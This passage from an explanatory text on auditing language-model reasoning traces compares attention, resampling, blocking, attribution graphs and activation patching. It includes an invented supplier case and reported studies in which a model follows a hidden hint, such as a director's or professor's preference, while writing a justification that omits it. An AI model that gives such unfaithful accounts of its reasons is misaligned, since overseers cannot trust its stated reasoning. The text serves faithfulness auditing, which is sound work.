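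Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention from all later tokens, not only from the answer. This matters because information can also reach the answer through the tokens in between. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked only the last token's attention to the question in a model that reads images and text. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532, still above guessing, because tokens between the question and the answer had already copied the question's content.

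Even when a sentence is completely blocked, its information can still reach later text through the sentences in between, which the model wrote while it could attend to the blocked one. If the model calculates 419,430 and then repeats the number, blocking the calculation leaves the repetition in the text. The test therefore measures what later text draws directly from the sentence, whereas resampling also includes the effects of everything the sentence led the model to write.

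| Test | What the auditor changes | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading attention | Nothing | Where heads attend | More attention means a larger effect |
| Resampling | The sentence and all text after it | Total effect, including through later sentences | Enough replacements differ in meaning, and the model does not restate the idea |
| Blocking attention | Access to the sentence, with the text fixed | Direct effect on later text | Token probabilities reflect meaning, and the model works normally with a gap |

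The two interventions agreed only weakly. Over all pairs of sentences, their average correlation was 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total, it was 0.34. Attention from receiver heads correlated with the blocking results at 0.19. Since even two causal tests of the same traces do not match closely, the low correlation between attention and resampling does not prove that the mismatch comes from attention alone.

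Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the tests measure partly different things. An auditor who wants to know whether the answer would have been different without a step needs resampling. Blocking is better for finding where the model used a particular intermediate result, and it doesn't require matching sentences between traces. *OBC-Prune* (2026) uses blocking to weight the sentences of a trace, and corrects for the advantage that early sentences have because more text follows them.

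### Following influence from the prompt through the trace

These tests concern steps within the trace, but an auditor may also want to know which part of the prompt influenced the answer through those steps. Standard attribution methods measure only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also measure its indirect influence through sentences the model has written.

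Suppose a prompt states that Anna has 3 boxes and that each box holds 4 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "Anna has 12 pens". An attribution method finds that the calculation depends equally on both statements. The answer takes 0.8 of its influence from the calculation and 0.2 directly from the second statement. Direct attribution then gives the number of boxes a score of 0, although the answer plainly depends on it. With the route through the calculation, the scores are

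0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the boxes and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for the pens in each box.

For a longer trace, write A for the table that contains the direct influence of every sentence on every later one. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along routes with two steps, and so on, so the total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Attention rollout uses the same idea to trace attention through layers, while this method traces influence through written sentences.

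It also makes similar simplifications. Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero, so a sentence that made the answer less likely seems to have had no effect. They scale the influences on each sentence to sum to 1, so even an answer that came entirely from the model's training would appear to depend fully on the text. They also assume that influence multiplies along a route. The versions they tested without the first two restrictions gave worse results.

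They compared the graph with direct attribution for five methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that receive a roughly equal part of the attribution, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how likely the model still is to produce its original output as they remove the highest-ranked sentences, so lower is better. Each cell gives direct attribution first and the graph second.

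| Attribution method | Coverage, Llama 3 3B | Coverage, Qwen 3 8B | Deletion, Llama 3 3B | Deletion, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.582 → 0.580 | 0.257 → 0.229 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.406 → 0.399 | 0.268 → 0.239 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
| Replace a sentence, compare output probability | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.230 → 0.425 | 0.289 → 0.213 | 0.195 → 0.154 |
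| Replace a sentence, compare all token probabilities | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.423 → 0.446 | 0.233 → 0.208 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| Replace a sentence with another model's predictions | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.250 → 0.436 | 0.283 → 0.204 | 0.202 → 0.149 |

The gain of up to 40% on average that Walker and Ewetz emphasise is in coverage, a measure that is easy to satisfy. With three relevant sentences and two irrelevant ones between them, a relevant sentence can receive any share between 1/6 and 1/2 of the total. An explanation that gave all five sentences 1/5 each would score a perfect 1 without distinguishing the relevant sentences from the irrelevant ones. A method can also earn a higher coverage score by showing what the model should have used, which is plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

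The deletion results are better evidence. The graph improved the score in every comparison, by 16% on average for the word problems and by 11% for two other tasks. Those gains suggest that direct attribution misses influence that passes through the trace. They provide little evidence about attention, because Walker and Ewetz tested it only in combination with integrated gradients. In Qwen 3 8B, the graph improved that combination's score by only 2%. The methods that replace sentences still scored better, though they have an advantage because the deletion test also replaces sentences.

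### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all

A graph of this kind assigns influence to the trace without checking that the answer needs it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested this by activation patching. They gave a model a question with reasoning text and an answer, then replaced the vectors at the reasoning tokens in one layer with vectors from a run without the reasoning. If the answer's log-probability drops, the model was using those vectors. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen vectors elsewhere in the prompt. Writing Δr for the drop from the reasoning tokens and Δc for the drop from the control, they computed

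index = (Δr − Δc) / (Δr + Δc),

and set negative values and cases with almost no drop to zero. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. Equal drops give 0, because disturbing any part of the prompt would have done as much harm.

The next table shows six of the eleven models they tested on 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several facts to answer.

| Model | Average index over layers | Layers with an average index above 0 |
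|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 32 of 32 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 20 of 32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 11 of 28 |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 1 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0 of 36 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning, not size alone, makes a model depend more on reasoning text. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores much higher on their index of this dependence than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. How much a model's answer depends on the written steps can also vary widely between problems. On 20 school mathematics problems, the index for another model, DialoGPT-large, ranged from 0, on five of them, to 0.87.

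The low values are weak evidence that models ignore their own reasoning, because the models did not write the text in these tests. For StrategyQA, the text was facts and intermediate questions from the dataset. For a third set of questions, about common misconceptions, the text was only an instruction to think step by step, so an index near zero is unsurprising because the prompt contained no reasoning to use. The replacement vectors also came from a shorter prompt, which had different words at the same positions.

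A low index in one layer can also mean that the information had already moved to other positions, as "Friday" moved to the period in the two-layer example. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret a low index only as a sign that the reasoning positions no longer matter in that layer. A high index is more informative because the control rules out the possibility that the model is just sensitive to replaced vectors in general.

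### An audit of a stated justification

Suppose a company uses a model to choose between two suppliers. The prompt describes both and mentions that the director prefers supplier B. The model writes that B delivers more reliably and chooses B, without mentioning the director. In the receiver heads, 30% of the answer's attention goes to the sentence about reliability and 1% to the remark about the director. An auditor who relied on the heatmap would report that the model chose B for its reliability.

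The auditor then runs five tests of 100 runs each, with these invented results:

| Remark about the director | Reasoning | Runs that choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Model writes a new trace | 90 |
| Absent | Model writes a new trace | 30 |
| Present | Sentence about reliability replaced, rest written anew | 88 |
| Present | Original trace kept | 93 |
| Absent | Original trace kept | 36 |

The first two rows show that the remark has a large effect overall. In the third row, the justification hardly matters as long as the remark is present, provided the auditor has checked that the model doesn't bring up reliability again. A difference of two runs in 100 is well within random variation.

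The last two rows separate the effect of the justification from that of the hint. The model reads the same justification, a sentence about reliability, in both rows, and only the hint differs. If the justification had decided the answer, the model would have chosen B about equally often in both. Instead, the number falls from 93 to 36, so the hint affected the answer directly rather than through the written reasoning. The attention weights might be almost the same in both rows, because the model can attend to the justification in either case.

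The auditor can also replace the remark with one that favours supplier A, to make sure the effect doesn't come from a gap in the prompt.

If the last row had instead shown the original trace still leading to B in 88 runs without the remark, the hint would have affected the answer through the text of the trace. Macar and colleagues found this pattern when they gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the first sentence of each trace to a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

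The share of runs that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues picked the traces by hand, so the result does not show how common such influence is.

The auditor can apply the same procedure to the supplier's trace. If the share of runs that choose B jumps after the sentence about reliability, that sentence contributed to the decision, even if the model wrote it only because of the director's preference. If the share rises a little with every sentence, the heatmap highlights only one of many biased steps, and not the director's remark that led to them.
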